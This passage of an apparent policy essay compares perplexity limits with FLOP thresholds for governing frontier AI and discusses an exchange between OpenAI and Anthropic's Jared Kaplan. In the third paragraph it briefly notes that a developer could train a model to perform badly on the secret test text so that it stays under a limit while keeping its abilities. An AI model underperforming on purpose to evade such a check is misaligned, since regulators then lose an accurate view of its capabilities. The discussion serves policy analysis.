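A perplexity limit would work better than a FLOP threshold in one version of the earlier case. Suppose the new method helps a model learn more from its main training run. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would then predict text about as well as an older model trained with 10^24 FLOP, so it would reach the same perplexity limit without anyone revising it.

A threshold based on perplexity would fail if a method improved a model's reasoning after the main training run. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps, does not reduce its perplexity. A model could therefore become much more capable while its score stayed the same. The score also depends on the test text, so somebody would have to choose that text, keep it secret and replace it when it went out of date. The range that Pachocki considers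 important is only 0.02 wide, and changing the text could easily move a model's score by more than that.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer might train a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other abilities. Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can improve its reasoning without improving its predictions of text.

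His objections are convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against one that also uses training compute and tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's statement about reasoning supports the first objection. Kaplan's reply did not propose a body with power to revise thresholds either. Under both companies' approaches, the developers would have to agree among themselves whenever a limit needed to change, and a company that expected to reach the next limit first would have the most to gain from raising it.
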